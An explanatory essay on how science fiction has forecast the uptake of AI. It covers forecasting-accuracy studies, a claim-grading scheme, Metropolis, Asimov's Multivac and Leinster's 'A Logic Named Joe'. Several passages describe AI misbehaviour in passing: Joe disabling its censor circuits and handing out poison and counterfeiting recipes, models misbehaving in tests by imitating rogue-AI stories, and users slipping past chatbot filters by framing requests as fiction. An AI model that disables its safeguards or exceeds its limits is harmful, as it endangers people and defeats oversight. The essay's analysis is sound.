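# How well science fiction has forecast the social uptake of AI

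## What fiction says about living with AI, and in what sense it forecasts

Science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of novels, plays, films and television series in which machines think, talk or act somewhat as people do. In its report on stories about AI, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces the idea to Homer's *Iliad*, of about 800 BCE. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) brought the idea into the industrial age, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) robot workers revolt against their human masters. Most people now know the idea from film and television. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), stops cooperating with its crew and turns off their life support. Samantha, the AI assistant in *Her* (2013), falls in love with a human.

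The nearest real counterpart to such characters is the chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Today's chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Stone (2025) explains in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next word in a conversation. It adds that word and predicts the one after, until the reply is complete. Because the training text includes conversations, the continuation comes out as an answer, and the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language strengthens the impression of talking to a person.

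A story can be right about the technology, such as whether a machine can hold a conversation, and wrong about its uptake, or the reverse. Uptake covers who uses the technology, how many people do, for what, in what form and how society responds.

### The car and the traffic jam

Science fiction writers have a stock remark about this difference, usually that a good story "should be able to predict not the automobile but the traffic jam". Quotation pages, among them Lex Books' *Quotes by Frederik Pohl*, credit it to Pohl, an American science fiction writer and editor, without giving a source. In *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, O'Toole (2025) found an older version in a 1953 essay (probably *Social Science Fiction*, published that year) by Isaac Asimov, the American writer known for stories about robots. Asimov wrote that an automobile was easy to predict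 in 1880, but that it was "very hard to predict a traffic problem".

The American novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen what the car would do to courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois said that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but hardly any can predict how the drive-in will change the sexual behaviour of teenagers. Doctorow (2014), in *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard*, extended the example to surveillance, adding that teenagers who wanted to drive had to carry a government-issued photo ID, which helped accustom a whole country to the authorities counting and recording people.

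Asimov returned to the car in a 1965 essay and worked through the reasoning. If factories make millions of cars that almost anyone can afford, people can live further from work, so suburbs grow. People in the suburbs then drive into the city each morning and need somewhere to park. Each step is easy to follow, but to find the next one a writer has to think about prices, housing and working hours instead of the engine. H. G. Wells did foresee some of these effects in *Anticipations* (1901), though in a book of essays and not in a story.

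Just as a forecast of the car could have included the parking problem, a forecast of talking machines could include the social problems they cause. These might be something like a quarrel between spouses over how much one of them confides in the machine, or a rule about which employees must use it.

### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two scholars at Cambridge, produced the most widely used classification of what stories about AI foresee beyond the machine itself. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a corresponding fear.

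| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In their account, control links a hope to its fear. The pair that concerns work is ease and obsolescence. A clerk who hands a dull report to a machine and goes home early has ease. If the clerk's employer controls the machine and no longer needs the clerk, the same machine writing the same report makes the clerk obsolete.

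Gratification and alienation concern companionship. The fear of alienation grows as the machine becomes a better companion, because a person with a tireless and agreeable partner at home has less reason to put up with other people.

Surveillance fits less neatly. It belongs with dominance, since a government or company that can watch everyone has power over others. But Cave and Dihal pair dominance with the fear that the machine will rebel, while people under surveillance usually worry that the machine works well for somebody else. None of the eight headings directly covers that worry. If the 300 works are a fair sample, people have told many more stories about machines that disobey than about machines that obey the wrong people. Immortality and inhumanity have little to do with any of the three areas.

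In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explained why hopes for AI bring fears with them. People want things from AI that only a being with human-like qualities could give, and a machine with those qualities could also decide not to give them. This explains the fear of an uprising well, but it explains the fear of obsolescence less well, because that fear doesn't involve the machine refusing to work.

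The scheme has since been used outside literary studies. *Scary Robots*, a study of public responses to AI, took from it the eight claims that people were asked to judge. The scheme sorts what people imagine, but it doesn't show whether they imagined correctly.

### The objection that science fiction is about the present

Many writers would say that nobody should check their stories against events. The best-known statement of this view is by the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, in her introduction to the 1976 Ace edition of *The Left Hand of Darkness*. She objected to the common description of science fiction as extrapolation, in which the writer takes a current trend, intensifies it and extends it into the future. She compared this method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people over many years. Just as the mice nearly always get cancer, she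 argued, strict extrapolation nearly always arrives at the end of human liberty or the end of life on Earth.

Le Guin instead treated the novel as a thought experiment, in which the writer supposes that something is so and sees what happens, in order to describe the world as it is. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," Le Guin wrote, leaving prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. Le Guin's androgynous characters are an observation about people now, not a prediction about human bodies in a thousand years' time.

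A second version of the objection deals with AI in particular. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argued that drama decides what fictional machines are like. A film needs a character who wants something and can obstruct others, so the AI is given a will, a face and usually a human actor. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2015), looks human enough for the audience, like the young man who falls for her, to forget that she is a machine. Hermann reads HAL, which blames human error for its own faults, as a picture of organisations that cannot admit their flaws. Viewers who take such characters literally will worry about conscious robots and overlook the present risks Hermann lists, in which governments and companies use AI to score, nudge, discriminate against, exploit and surveil people. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further, arguing that literal readings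 of fiction are causing real-world harm.

Hermann's version is the more serious of the two for using stories as forecasts. Le Guin denies that writers mean to predict, but an unintended prediction can still come true. Hermann gives a reason to expect particular mistakes. If writers choose a machine's features because they make good scenes, those features will match real machines only by luck.

Even so, whether fiction misleads people about AI depends on when the question is asked. Hermann quotes a 2018 report in which a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, complained that popular culture had led the public to picture AI as a humanoid robot or as a highly intelligent, disembodied voice that could help with all sorts of tasks. The committee was right that no such assistant existed in 2018. But by the end of 2025, Stone could describe AI tools that wrote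 music and essays and talked people through their relationship problems, and the second picture had become a fair description of an ordinary product.

People use stories as forecasts whether or not they should. Le Guin complains of this in her introduction, describing a society that puts "an entirely mistaken trust in its artists". Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid his fictional robots to harm people, appeared in a 100-page US Navy report, according to the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. Dihal finds this "slightly terrifying", because the Laws are a storytelling device. Others use fiction carefully and deliberately. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) draws on interviews with technologists and writers, and on an analysis of almost 100 recent works for themes that matter to policy in the near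 future. Cave and Dihal argue that imagined AI can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate real AI, however little the two resemble each other.

So fiction can be tested as a forecast without faulting the author. If an official treats Asimov's Laws as a design for safe robots, we can ask whether robots built that way would be safe. A negative answer would not count against Asimov, who based his plots on the ways the Laws go wrong. Le Guin's objection still holds for works that make no checkable claim about the future, such as *The Left Hand of Darkness*.

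### Predictions, warnings and thought experiments

A mismatch between a story about the future and later events means different things for different stories, so it helps to ask what each story was written to do.

Some stories set a development in a particular year, so readers can later check whether it happened by then. *2001: A Space Odyssey* has a computer that converses and reasons aboard a spacecraft in the year of its title, and the film *I, Robot* (2004) has robot servants everywhere in 2035. But a date in a story is not always meant literally. Le Guin's novel opens in the "Ekumenical Year 1490–97", and she remarked that surely nobody believed that.

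Other stories are warnings, and their writers hope to be wrong. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that writers' visions of the future are often awful warnings about what could happen rather than what will. In a 1970s lecture, *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, Pohl compared such a story to a dentist who says you will lose a tooth if nobody fills it, except that the story leaves the "if" unspoken. His example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a book that will never come true and that Huxley never meant to come true.

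In a thought experiment, a writer works out what would follow from a supposition, which may itself be absurd. Asimov gave his robots "positronic" brains, named after the positron, a particle that destroys itself on meeting an electron. A real brain of that kind would burn itself out at once. This does not matter, because Asimov wanted to know how people would live with intelligent machines once they were common, and readers can still judge whether he got that right.

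Warnings are harder to judge than weather forecasts because a story can change what happens. A self-defeating forecast helps to prevent what it describes. If enough people read a novel about a police state and vote to prevent one, the novel will look like a bad prediction because it worked as a warning. A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it describes. Pohl had this in mind when he called science fiction a mail-order catalogue of possible futures, from which people can pick the ones they would like and try to make them real. A forecast can also fulfil itself without anybody choosing that future. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Stone interviewed, suggests that AI models sometimes misbehave in tests because they are imitating stories about rogue AI in their training text.

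Pohl concluded from this that only incomplete or unreliable predictions are useful. If a fortune-teller correctly tells you that a truck will kill you at the door, the prediction is useless because nothing you do can change the outcome. A rain forecast is useful because it is incomplete. The rain will come anyway, but you can still avoid getting wet. So a warning that did not come true proves little by itself. People may have heeded it, or it may simply have been wrong, and telling which requires evidence that somebody acted on it. Without that evidence, "the warning worked" could be used to defend any story whose prediction failed.

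One book can serve several of these purposes, with different results for each. The central warning of *The Space Merchants*, which Pohl wrote with Cyril Kornbluth around 1950, is that advertising could come to govern nearly everything people do. Looking back about twenty years later, Pohl did not think the advertising industry had moved particularly far in that direction. The details they had added to make the warning believable proved more accurate. Their characters wear filters against polluted air in the street, and Pohl had since seen people wearing them in Tokyo and London. Overpopulation and the ruin of fresh water, both background in the novel, had become public worries.

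Here an author is judging his own work, and he chose which details to count. Pohl knew that such lists prove little. He said writers had described so many thousands of machines and gadgets that it would be remarkable if none had ever appeared, and that as far as he knew nobody had compiled a "batting average" for the genre.

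## How to score a story as a forecast

The study closest to Pohl's missing batting average dates from 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American funder Open Philanthropy, explains how it came about in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at such predictions, and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right.

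Karnofsky therefore looked for people who became famous for something else. He remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three", looked up their names, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score them. They were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This method is a decent guard against choosing writers because their predictions came true, but not a perfect one, since a writer whose futures soon looked silly might never have joined the Big Three.

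### Three novelists, scored on their essays

Arb's researchers gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction that the three men wrote. They searched the files for wording typical of predictions, checked the results by hand and dropped anything unrelated to technology. For each prediction, they estimated how many years ahead the author was looking. Most predictions had no date, so the researchers generally used the average number of years ahead for that author's dated predictions. With help from contractors, they judged each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous.

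They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got a 1 if people generally knew it already, a 2 if experts agreed on it, and a 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend of the time. It got a 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 if there was no trend to go by. One of Asimov's harder predictions, made in 1964, was that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition in preparation. Arb marked it right. Asimov also predicted that year that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road, which Arb marked wrong.

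The table gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. The last column counts them as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Right, without the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

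Karnofsky sums these up as about half for Asimov, much the same for Clarke and "closer to 35%" for Heinlein. He was impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were detailed and not obvious. He found Clarke solid but harder to judge, and thought Heinlein looked unserious. On predictions of difficulty 4 or 5, leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were also easy, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

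Arb also sorted the predictions by subject, separating those purely about what a technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky cared most about the first group, but predictions about uptake belong in the second. Subtracting his figures for pure technology from his totals gives a comparison he doesn't make himself. The three writers were right in 110 of 216 clear cases (51%) on pure technology and 61 of 173 (35%) in the second group, and each of them did worse in the second group. The gap is only suggestive, because it may partly reflect differences in difficulty and Clarke supplied most of the cases. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts the success rate for predictions about politics and society slightly above the rate for technology, but that is an editor's impression and not based on a count.

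Asimov's 1964 article imagining a visit to the World's Fair of 2014 suggests how a writer can be right about a machine but wrong about its uptake. In 2014, Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964* sorted his predictions into those that had come true, those that hadn't, and those about things that engineers could build but few people used. Moving pavements run through airports but not city centres. Asimov thought glowing wall panels would make windows old-fashioned, but people who own flat screens still want windows.

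Arb took no predictions from fiction, so these numbers don't measure how well stories forecast. Clarke's score includes his essays on communications satellites but not HAL, whom he created with the director Stanley Kubrick. An essayist asked about the year 2014 is at least trying to say what will happen. If Hermann is right that writers give fictional machines whatever features make good scenes, a novelist's stories should be less accurate forecasts than the same novelist's essays, but Arb's data can't show whether they are.

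### What counts as a good rate

Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine". Getting half of one's predictions right could be impressive, or it could be what anyone would get by tossing a coin for each. He compares the Big Three with *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later assessment judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) surveys past studies of technology forecasts, which reported accuracy rates from 14% to about 80%.

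Much of that range comes from the scoring rules. The 14% is for forecasts at least 11 years ahead, and an event counted only if it missed the forecast year by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A device forecast for 20 years ahead, for example, had to appear between years 14 and 26. The 80% is for forecasts about computers and communication, made in 1967 for the year 2000. Forecasts in other fields from the same set scored under 50%.

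Scoring rules also explain the sharpest disagreement about Arb's study. Spicer notes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that such scoring is open to debate, and refers readers to Dan Luu, a software engineer. Luu took an existing list of well-known professional futurists and graded their predictions as written. Patrick Dixon got 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had been too vague to score, and nobody on the list did well. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu checked the list of predictions that one of them had cited and found that 4 of the 59 he could rate were correct.

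Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions but marks a near miss as a miss, and on that rule the Big Three would land somewhere between the last two columns of the table. He would also have refused to score some predictions that Arb marked right, including a statement that something "may well" happen, which no event could have proved false. He still puts all three novelists clearly ahead of the futurists, so the dispute is more about what counts as "fine" than about the novelists. Karnofsky's larger argument depended on past futurism being respectable, and at several points he chose the more generous reading. Luu's figures are weak in a different way, because they rest on one person's strict reading of a few dozen statements per futurist.

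A story's score can depend on who marks it. Spicer, who works for the organisation Sage, asked language models to repeat Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. The first model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text, depending on the run, and a later model found between 12 and 17. In a typical run, ten predictions matched ones that Arb had found, and the model gave seven of those ten the same mark as Arb on a three-point scale. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions several times to bring the marks closer together, and Asimov's predictions in the article were explicit. Spicer's first open question is whether the method would work on texts where the predictions are implicit, as they are in novels.

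Kott and Perconti collected military forecasts made in the 1990s for the year 2020. One of their five sources was a novel, a 1991 adventure story by Ralph Peters, then an American intelligence officer in Europe. They drew 12 statements from it, reworded them as plain assertions, and pooled them with statements from reports and articles to make 81 in all. Ten senior army scientists then marked the statements in their own fields as true, false, "somewhat true", "half true" or "mostly true", with the last three each worth a fraction of a point. Kott and Perconti judged the overall accuracy quite high and called some of the novel's technology uncanny, which they attributed to Peters's job.

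Their study shows that researchers can score fiction alongside sober reports. But they counted a technology as having arrived once a finished system had passed its tests, whether or not any army used it, because they thought the spread of weapons depends on politics and war. A study of uptake would need to measure the spread they left out.

### Claims, grades and flags

A story about AI therefore needs more than one overall verdict. The first step is to split it into individual claims that somebody could check. Suppose a novel from 1990 shows London in 2020, where most families rent a kitchen robot that chats with the grandparents while it cooks, and the neighbours campaign against the noise. The novel makes five kinds of claim.

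| Kind of claim | What it states | In the kitchen-robot novel |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | what the machine can do | It can hold a conversation and cook a meal |
| Form | what the machine is like and where people meet it | It is a robot that stands in the kitchen |
| Users | who uses it, how many, for what | Most families rent one, and the grandparents talk to it |
| Social response | how other people and institutions react | The neighbours campaign against it |
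| Date | when all this happens | 2020 |

Scoring the novel's claims one at a time is easier than deciding whether the whole book "came true". The predicted capability is half right, since machines in 2020 could hold a simple conversation but couldn't cook a family dinner. The predicted form is wrong, because people mostly talked to software in phones and smart speakers.

Each claim gets one of five grades:

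- *Hit*: the claim is true as the story states it.
- *Partial hit*: the main part is true, but something that the story states plainly is wrong, such as the number of users.
- *Miss*: the time has come and the claim is false.
- *Not yet due*: the story's date lies ahead, or there is no date and the thing hasn't happened.
- *Too vague to score*: no event would clearly make the claim true or false.

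The fourth grade gives stories without dates an advantage, because their claims can be scored as hits but hardly ever as misses. Arb assigned dates to such claims, which makes every claim scoreable but attributes to the author a prediction they didn't make. It seems better to leave these claims open and report their number beside the hits.

Publishers sometimes change the dates in a story. In the original version of Asimov's "Robbie", household robots are common by 1982, but later reprints change the year to 1996. Ray Bradbury's story about an automatic house that keeps running after its owners die was first set in 1985 and later moved to 2026. The fair date to grade is the one in the first published version, since later dates benefit from hindsight.

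A grade doesn't show how hard the claim was to make or why it came true, so two flags go with it. The first marks a claim about something already under way when the author wrote, and corresponds roughly to the lower half of Arb's difficulty scale. The second marks a claim that may have helped to bring about what it predicted, because the people who built, bought or paid for the thing knew the story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives space travel as an example. Arguably, the American government could never have spent so much on its space programme if science fiction hadn't made the public want one.

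Neither flag changes the grade, because a writer who described a trend correctly was still correct, and a story that inspired an invention still showed it first. But flagged hits are weaker evidence of foresight. The second flag should be used cautiously, because a resemblance between a product and a film doesn't prove that the designers had the film in mind.

### How many hits luck produces

A hit rate is impressive only if it exceeds the base rate, the rate at which similar claims come true by chance or by simple extrapolation. For example, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be in wide use by 2019. They were, but their use had been rising steadily and would have had to collapse for him to be wrong. Luu objects that hits like this one give no evidence about the bold ideas Kurzweil is known for.

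A long shot needs the same caution if enough people are taking long shots. If 300 works about AI, the number that Cave and Dihal surveyed, each made 5 checkable claims, there would be 1,500 claims. If each claim were a wild guess with a 4% chance of coming true, luck alone would produce about 60 hits. A book that listed only those hits and left out the other 1,440 or so claims would make science fiction seem to have foreseen the modern world. This false impression of foresight, which arises when people remember and list only the predictions that succeeded, is called the selection effect.

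On the same assumptions, about 55 of the 300 works will contain at least one hit by luck alone, and four or five will contain two or more. Critics looking back will call those few eerily accurate. The total number of hits would have to be well above 60 to suggest real foresight. If the claims were independent, chance would rarely produce more than about 75 hits. But writers borrow from each other, so hits and misses cluster, and the threshold should be higher still.

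The real base rate is unknown, and 4% is only an illustration. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction estimates that for every correct prediction in the genre, a dozen were wrong, or right only if one stretches the facts a little. That implies a success rate of about 8%, though this figure isn't based on a count either. Time's *A Century Of Science Fiction* says the genre's record is impressive "if you squint hard and ignore most of the evidence".

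Two kinds of list that circulate online show the selection effect. The first covers technologies that fiction predicted, from Cyrano de Bergerac's space rocket of 1657 to the present. It includes a technology only if it now exists, so it cannot contain a miss. The second collects stories whose date has passed, whether or not the prediction came true. It includes Asimov's "Runaround", with its mining stations on Mercury by 2005, and many nuclear wars, plagues and Moon colonies that never happened. These expired stories are the better starting point for estimating how often writers are right. Even so, they are a skewed sample, since they come only from authors who tied their story to a year, many of whom cared more about a dramatic disaster than a likely one.

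The works graded under assistants, companionship, work and surveillance were chosen to cover each field, not sampled at random, and include both famous and obscure stories. Their grades show which kinds of claim tend to go right or wrong in those works, but they don't measure how often science fiction is right overall.

### When a story counts as evidence

Anyone who wants to use fiction to look ahead has a different problem from the person marking old predictions. The forecaster sees that many stories show some development X and wants to know whether that makes X more likely. The answer depends on a likelihood ratio:

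likelihood ratio = (chance that stories show X if X is coming) ÷ (chance that stories show X if X is not coming)

Suppose that stories showed 60% of the technologies that later became common and 40% of those that never did. A technology's appearance in stories would then multiply the odds that it will become common by 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If a forecaster gave a new device a 20% chance of becoming common before looking at any fiction, the odds would be 1 to 4. Finding the device in stories would raise the odds only slightly, to 1.5 to 4, or a chance of about 27%.

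If stories showed both groups equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the forecaster should ignore the stories. This is a serious possibility for a genre that has shown almost everything. A ratio below 1 would mean that writers are drawn to things that don't happen, so many stories about X would be a mild reason to doubt X.

A list of successful predictions isn't enough to calculate this ratio. The upper figure also requires counting the technologies that became common without appearing in fiction first, and the lower figure requires counting the technologies that never arrived, whether or not there were stories about them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that early science fiction largely missed the computer because its writers were so taken with robots. That omission lowers the upper figure, but a list of successful predictions would leave it out. Deliberate scenarios about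 AI are easier to test than novels because their writers commit to dates and numbers.

### *Metropolis* and the year 2026

Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927) is a good case to grade because journalists praised its foresight in 2026. In its city, the rich live high in towers while workers below keep the machines running. The city's ruler orders an inventor to make a robot look like Maria, a woman the workers follow, and the false Maria goads them into a revolt that floods their own homes.

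The first thing to check is the date. Glasenapp (2026), in *Fritz Lang's 'Metropolis'*, written for the German broadcaster DW, states flatly that the story unfolds in 2026. Gizmodo's *The Vision of 2026 in ‘Metropolis’ Is Spot On* more cautiously ties the year to the 1984 version re-scored by the Italian musician Giorgio Moroder. Thea von Harbou, who wrote the film with Lang, also wrote the novel, and she opened it by declaring that it was a book neither of today nor of the future. That is poor support for a dated forecast. A grader should treat 2026 as a late addition and read the original as a picture of some distant time. If one accepts the year anyway, for the sake of the anniversary, the main claims score as follows.

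| Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot can pass in person for a particular human being | Capability | Miss | |
| The obedient machine takes the form of a woman | Form | Partial hit | |
| The ruler has the only such machine and uses it against the workers | Users | Miss | |
| Workers follow the machine into a revolt, then burn it | Social response | Miss | |
| The city's machines need crowds of labourers day and night | Form | Miss | |
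| Workers live underground, beneath the towers of the rich | Social response | Miss | |
| The rich live well on the labour of people they never meet | Social response | Hit | Already under way |
| All this happens in 2026 | Date | Miss | |

The robot comes closest to a hit when it is judged on something other than its body. Glasenapp grants that nobody has yet built an android that appears flawlessly human. Gizmodo cites deepfakes, the AI-made images and recordings that impersonate real people, and counts the film as right about technology that dupes the masses. That broad claim is true, but propagandists were already using print, film and radio to dupe people when Lang was shooting, so it would be flagged as already under way. The film's new claim was narrower, that people who know Maria could meet her double and not tell the difference, and it is false. Gizmodo's other point about the robot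 holds up better. Companies did give their voice assistants female voices, but not a woman's body, so this is a partial hit. It isn't flagged as self-fulfilling because Gizmodo gives no evidence that the designers took the idea from Lang.

The factory scenes in *Metropolis* are as grim as today's fears about automation, but they show a different problem. In Lang's city, automation creates an endless need for exhausted workers, and the ruler struggles to keep them at work. Gizmodo counts this as an error, because a few people now oversee processes that would once have needed many. Glasenapp sets Lang's humans in the service of machines beside today's reports about which jobs AI will replace, but these are opposite fears. Lang's workers suffer because the machines can't run without them. A viewer who took the film as a forecast would have prepared for a shortage of labourers. The narrower claim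 that machines set the pace of work does hold in many workplaces, but it already held in 1927, when Ford's moving assembly line was more than ten years old.

The class divide is the most admired prediction in *Metropolis* but the least useful for judging the film as a forecast. Gizmodo finds the film "scarily on the mark" about workers' rights and out-of-touch industrialists, but the same criticism of society would have fit almost any decade since 1927, and it would also have fit 1827. The base rate for "there will be rich owners and poor workers" is close to 100%, so the film earns almost no credit for getting it right. Lang added a city with the classes stacked above and below ground, and no such city exists.

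Gizmodo counted seven things the film got right and three it got wrong. The seven include the shape of its cars, which "sort of" resemble Tesla's Cybertruck, and the idea that people should destroy the machines, which is an opinion and can't come true. The video call is a fair hit, but stories had featured videophones since the late nineteenth century, and engineers were demonstrating early versions around the time of the premiere. The three errors include open lifts that never stop, which passengers must jump into as they pass. Gizmodo is glad the future didn't bring them, but German office workers were already riding in them every day in the 1920s.

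## Everyday assistants: the form AI took and how fast it spread

By late 2026, most people who used general-purpose AI did so through a text box on a phone or computer. They typed or spoke a question, a company's data centre produced the answer, and few paid for it. Writers of the 1940s and 1950s had imagined the same job being done by a giant computer, a robot servant and, in one case, a terminal in the living room.

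### The giant computer

Multivac, a government computer that answers questions on any subject, appears in more than a dozen stories that Asimov published between 1955 and 1983. In "Franchise" (1955), it is half a mile long. For the American election of 2008, it picks a single voter, questions him, and works out from his answers who has won every office in the country. "The Last Question" (1956) gives Multivac miles of flashing panels and attendants who feed it data, rephrase questions so that it can handle them, and translate the answers. When two drunk attendants wonder whether anyone could ever stop the stars from running down, one puts the question into symbols, and Multivac prints that it has insufficient data. Today's chatbots accept questions in ordinary language, but they are more likely than Multivac to make up an answer.

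Science fiction's biggest error here was about who would use AI. Asimov's Multivac serves the state and its specialists. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults for Elon University, in which 55% of ChatGPT users used it only for personal matters and 6% only for business.

In the introduction to his 1986 collection *Robot Dreams*, Asimov explained why he had been wrong about the size of computers. He could picture a more powerful computer only as one with more vacuum tubes, so his fictional computer Multivac grew to the size of a city. He didn't realize that computers would shrink until they had started to.

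Asimov's Multivac was partly accurate, because chatbots also run on enormous machines, although their users never see them. Later in "The Last Question", in a scene set about 20,000 years in the future, a man takes a two-inch cube out of his pocket and uses it to question a computer a thousand feet across on another world. The cube connects through hyperspace instead of a mobile network, but it is otherwise much like a phone with a chatbot on it.

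### The household robot

Robots in the home are an older idea than Multivac and have lasted longer on screen. The robot in Asimov's "Robbie" is a nursemaid who plays hide-and-seek with a small girl and snatches her from the path of a tractor, but he can't speak. In *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin sees the first mobile robot with a voice in 2002, six years after Robbie's makers sold him. By then the public has turned against robots, and between 2003 and 2007 most governments ban them from Earth except for research.

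In 1986 Asimov thought events were proving him right. Robots were welding and painting in factories, and several firms were working on home robots with "a vaguely human appearance". He admitted that the factory machines were little more than computerised levers.

Forty years later, the robots in ordinary homes are mostly vacuum cleaners. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most of them for domestic chores. Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, few of them to households. In late 2026, humanoids were mainly doing trial jobs in factories, such as picking and packing parts. The company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid, in October 2025, and planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it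 hadn't learned.

Machines learned to talk before they could look after a child, the reverse of the order Asimov imagined. The usual explanation is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that we don't notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels hard to us, but he thought it may not need much computation.

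Emptying a dishwasher is hard for a robot. It has to see a wet glass behind a plate, estimate how slippery it is, grip it hard enough to lift but not to break, and adjust when the glass starts to slide. People can't write down the rules for this because they don't know how they do it themselves.

Moravec's paradox alone doesn't explain chatbots. Conversation wasn't among the tasks Moravec considered easy for computers, and they stayed bad at it for decades after 1988. They improved once engineers could train models on the enormous amount of text that people had already written, whereas no comparable record exists of what people's fingers feel when they pick up a glass.

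Even solving the dishwasher problem wouldn't make robots spread as fast as chatbots. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair every robot. A household robot that worked perfectly would probably spread about as fast as the washing machine did.

### Leinster's terminal

Ten years before "The Last Question", Will F. Jenkins, an American who wrote as Murray Leinster, had come much closer. *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) describes "logics", which look like television sets with keys and stand in every home. People type in what they want, and the logic puts through a video call, shows a programme, looks up a share price or does the children's homework. The information comes from "tanks", buildings full of recorded facts, connected across the country. A censor circuit blocks dangerous or indecent questions, and the screen announces that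 public policy forbids the service.

The narrator repairs logics for the Logics Company. One logic, Joe, leaves the factory with a tiny defect that gives it ambition. Joe isn't malicious and only wants to be as useful as possible, so it disables the censor circuits across the network and has every logic offer to tell people how to do anything they don't know how to do. A repairman asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife, and gets a recipe for a poison that will never be traced to him. A fourteen-year-old gets plans for a counterfeiting machine. A drunk asks how to hide his drinking and makes a fortune from the cure he is given. There are 54 more robberies than usual the next day.

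In Leinster's story, before Joe interferes, a logic mostly finds what people have recorded, as a search engine does. Afterwards it combines facts into a solution for the person asking, which is much closer to a chatbot. The characters immediately ask it about their marriages and money, which was a good guess at how people would use AI. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 49% of users said that a language model had played a role in managing a medical condition, 34% in a career change and 29% in a major financial decision.

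The censor circuits are also a good match for commercial chatbots, which refuse some requests for roughly the reasons the narrator gives, partly to protect children and partly to prevent crimes. A machine that judged each question as it came in was a new idea in 1946, although film studios and broadcasters were already censoring themselves.

Leinster's forecast of harm is harder to grade. People do get round the filters, for instance by presenting a request as part of a novel, and some have used chatbots to prepare violence. Police said that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that the answers repeated public information and came with warnings. Leinster described this kind of case, but his crime wave requires every filter to fail at once and every answer to be right.

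Leinster's clearest mistake about the machine was to make it infallible. His narrator says a logic can't make an error any more than other computers can, and he finds Joe, the odd one, by getting its address from another logic. Users today are warier. Two-thirds of those in the Elon survey check answers against other sources, and 51% have stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly.

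When the narrator begs a technician to shut the tank down, the technician replies that it does the computing for every business, carries 94% of television programmes and handles all calls. "Logics *are* civilization," he says, adding that people have forgotten how to live without them. This describes computer networks in 2026 fairly well, but AI less well. In the Elon survey, 18% of adults said that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. If chatbots disappeared tomorrow, it would be a serious nuisance for the 18%, but most other people would manage.

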